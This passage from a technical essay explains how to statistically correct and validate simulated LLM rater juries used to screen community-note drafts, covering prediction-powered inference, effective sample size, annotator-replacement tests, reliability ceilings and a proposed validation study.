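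The pooled correction is zero because the jury underestimates the left's approval and overestimates the right's by the same amount. A developer who pooled the ratings would see no error, even though the real partisan gap is 0.25 and the simulated gap is only 0.05.

This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals for such estimates without assuming anything about the quality of the predictions. Better predictions make the intervals narrower. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that the PPI estimate of an average is algebraically the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have known since the 1970s.

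The basic estimate relies fully on the simulation, which can backfire if the simulation is poor. A more general version adds a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average in the sample + λ × (simulated average over all notes − simulated average in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulation. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are biased. But if simulated ratings vary from note to note as much as human ones do, λ = 1 gives a more precise estimate than λ = 0 only when the two sets of ratings correlate at more than 0.5, and the best λ is about equal to their correlation.

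### When the correction goes wrong

The developer has to randomly choose which notes people rate, or at least know each note's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. If people rate only the notes that passed a filter, the correction holds only for those notes, which is another reason to release some rejected drafts at random.

The human raters also have to come from the population that the jury represents. Ratings from paid survey participants will shift the simulation toward that group, which may differ from the volunteers who rate notes on X. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Guerdan and colleagues that can adjust for such a mismatch, but only if the developer has a good model of either how the two populations differ or how people respond.

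The simulator must not have trained on the sampled ratings. If it did, it will predict them unusually well, and the correction will probably be too small.

Each new version of the writing model needs a new sample of human ratings. In the sympathetic-openings example, the correction for the right should go from −0.03 before training to −0.30 once every draft has a sympathetic opening. A developer who kept the old correction would overestimate the right's approval by 0.27.

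Simulated ratings need correcting even if the simulator is generally accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a researcher treated predicted labels that were 90% accurate as if they were human labels. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Small errors can make the intervals this unreliable when they depend on the variable under study, which in bridging is the rater's party.

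### A corrected average does not correct each note

The correction is useful for estimates across many notes, such as how conservatives rate a model's drafts on average, or whether a new version of the model does better than the old one. It cannot be used to identify which notes conservatives would accept. In the table above, adding 0.10 to the left's rating of every note and subtracting 0.10 from the right's would leave every note intercept unchanged. If the two corrections did not cancel, all the intercepts would move by the same amount, so the number of notes that pass the threshold could change but their order would not. In the earlier example of four notes, where the simulated averages matched the human ones, the correction would be zero and the jury would still pass the wrong two.

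A finer correction estimates the error separately for different kinds of notes. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Ludwig and colleagues that learns to predict the simulator's error from the features of each case, then subtracts it. This could help if, for example, simulated conservatives overrate any note that cites police statistics. But it needs more human ratings. If the errors typically vary by 0.25 from note to note, an overall correction estimated from 200 notes is typically off by about 0.02. If those notes are split evenly across ten topics, each topic's correction is typically off by about 0.06. Two notes with the same features also get the same correction, even if the simulator's errors on them differ.

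### How many human ratings a simulation saves

Since the developer has to collect some human ratings anyway, a simulation is worth the number of further ones it saves. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat human answers as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. They measure the benefit by the effective sample size, which is the number of human answers that would give the same precision without any simulation. For an average, with far more simulated ratings than human ones and the best choice of λ, it is

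effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

where n is the number of notes that people rated and ρ is the correlation between human and simulated ratings. The table applies this to the 200 notes.

| Correlation | Effective sample size | Human-rated notes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 220 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 251 | 51 |
| 0.60 | 313 | 113 |
| 0.80 | 556 | 356 |
| 0.90 | 1,053 | 853 |

Published gains are close to the one in the first row. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. This implies a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, unlimited predictions would have raised the gain only to about 14%. Krsteski and colleagues, who used 100 human responses in each of two large surveys, also gained at most 14%.

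Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher who has enough human answers to measure the model's bias might be just as happy using those answers alone. They expect larger gains in tasks such as labeling texts, where people disagree less. That may be true of rating uncontroversial notes, but not divisive ones.

Sometimes there are no human ratings to correct a simulation with, for instance on a topic where nobody has rated any notes yet. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, work out how many simulated answers to use in that case. Each additional answer narrows the confidence interval, but around the simulated average instead of the real one. In their example, real approval is 40% and simulated approval is 60%, and the interval no longer contains the real figure once there are about 18 or more simulated answers.

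The method uses calibration questions, for which human answers are already available. For each question, it calculates an interval from the first k simulated answers. It then picks the largest k for which the intervals rarely miss the human result, both at that k and at every smaller one. For yes-or-no questions, this k is roughly the number of people in a random sample that would be as accurate as the simulation. In this example, a random sample of six people would typically be off by 20 percentage points, so a simulated jury that is usually off by 20 points is only as accurate as about six people, even if it has thousands of raters. A jury that is usually off by five points is as accurate as about 100 people.

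Huang and colleagues tested the method on a survey of social opinions and an educational test. The intervals were as reliable as intended, and the models' usefulness varied substantially between the two subjects. However, the coverage guarantee applies only to questions drawn from the same source as the calibration questions, and it is loose when there are few calibration questions. With 100, the guaranteed coverage is only about 81% for an interval meant to have 95%.

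### Whether a model could take one rater's place

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with individual human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it beats at least half of the annotators by a statistically significant margin. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. At least one of six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, passed on nine of ten datasets.

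This test requires the same people to rate every item, which volunteers on a platform like X don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's rating and measures how well the three agree before and after. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably below 10%. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and 95 passed with each model's best prompt.

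No model passed on a dataset about persuasion, which may be closer to rating notes than most of the other datasets. Human agreement there was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing one of the three human ratings with Gemini 3.1 Pro's reduced agreement to 0.06.

Both tests reward agreement with the whole pool of raters, which is a problem for bridging. When Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. They suggest running the test within each group, so that a simulated conservative must agree with real conservatives about as well as another real conservative would. A stricter version also fails models that make ratings agree too much, and could catch simulated partisans who vary too little.

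### The ceiling set by human disagreement

As with the headline ratings, noise in a small human sample limits how closely even a perfect simulator can match it. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings of 234 short scenarios about harms from AI. Six or seven people rated each scenario for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. Inter-rater reliability averaged only 0.07, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same ratings.

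If r is the reliability of a single rating and k people rate each text, the highest correlation a simulator can expect with their average is

ceiling = √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

| Raters per text | Ceiling at reliability 0.07 | Ceiling at reliability 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Barnett and colleagues found the first set of human ratings too noisy to judge a model by, so they recruited 109 more people to rate 18 scenarios, which gave about 36 ratings per scenario. Ratings by OpenAI's o3-mini correlated with the human ones at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. If the reliability of a single human rating was still about 0.07, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach was about 0.85, which is close to the 0.79 for severity. But with only 18 scenarios, the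 true correlation for severity could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

Low reliability also undermines the annotator test. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or above. For a bridging simulator, the developer should calculate reliability within each party, because a note that every liberal accepts and every conservative rejects produces low agreement in a pooled sample even though the raters within each party all agree.

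Adding raters raises the highest accuracy possible when predicting averages, but not when predicting one person's answers, because that person may answer the same question differently on another day. Park and colleagues, whose work Hullman and colleagues summarize, simulated 1,000 people from long interviews and had those people retake a survey two weeks later. The simulations reproduced the original answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did.

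### A validation design

Suppose a developer wants to use a simulated jury to screen drafts written by a particular note-writing model. The following test would take 400 people about half an hour each, at 1.5 minutes per rating.

1. Choose the jury's prompt, scoring rule and cut-off using a separate set of notes, then leave them unchanged.
2. Take 200 drafts by the current version of the writing model, 100 at random from those the jury would pass and 100 at random from those it would reject. Half of each group should be on topics that played no part in building the jury, preferably about events after its language model's training data ends.
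3. Recruit 200 people from the left and 200 from the right whose ratings the jury has never learned from. Each person rates 20 drafts, so every draft gets 20 ratings from each side. If the jury needs to know a rater's position, estimate it from a few older notes.
4. Make the comparisons in the table below, separately for familiar and new topics. Weight the results to reflect how many drafts the jury really passes and rejects, except in the row that compares these two groups.

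| Question | Comparison | Results by side |
|---|---|---|
| Is the average right? | Human average minus simulated average | Left and right |
| Can the jury tell which drafts people like? | Correlation with human averages, next to the ceiling | Left and right |
| Could a simulated partisan replace a real one? | Annotator test within the party | Left and right |
| Do the passed drafts bridge? | Share with a human note intercept of at least 0.40, among passed and rejected drafts | Both together |
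| Is the simulation worth using? | Effective sample size | Left and right |

The developer can find the ceiling by comparing random halves of each side's raters, as in the factor-recovery test. At a reliability of 0.20, the ceiling with all 20 raters is about 0.91, so a correlation of 0.6 would leave plenty of room for improvement. At a reliability of 0.07, the ceiling is about 0.78, so the same correlation would be much closer to it.

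The design is too small for the factor-recovery test, which needs thousands of notes, and only just large enough to compare familiar topics with new ones. With 100 drafts on each kind of topic, a fall in correlation from 0.6 on familiar topics to 0.4 on new ones would be barely distinguishable from chance, so a developer who expects to screen mostly breaking news should use more drafts on new topics. The same people can rate drafts by later versions of the writing model, provided nobody has used their earlier ratings to retrain the jury.
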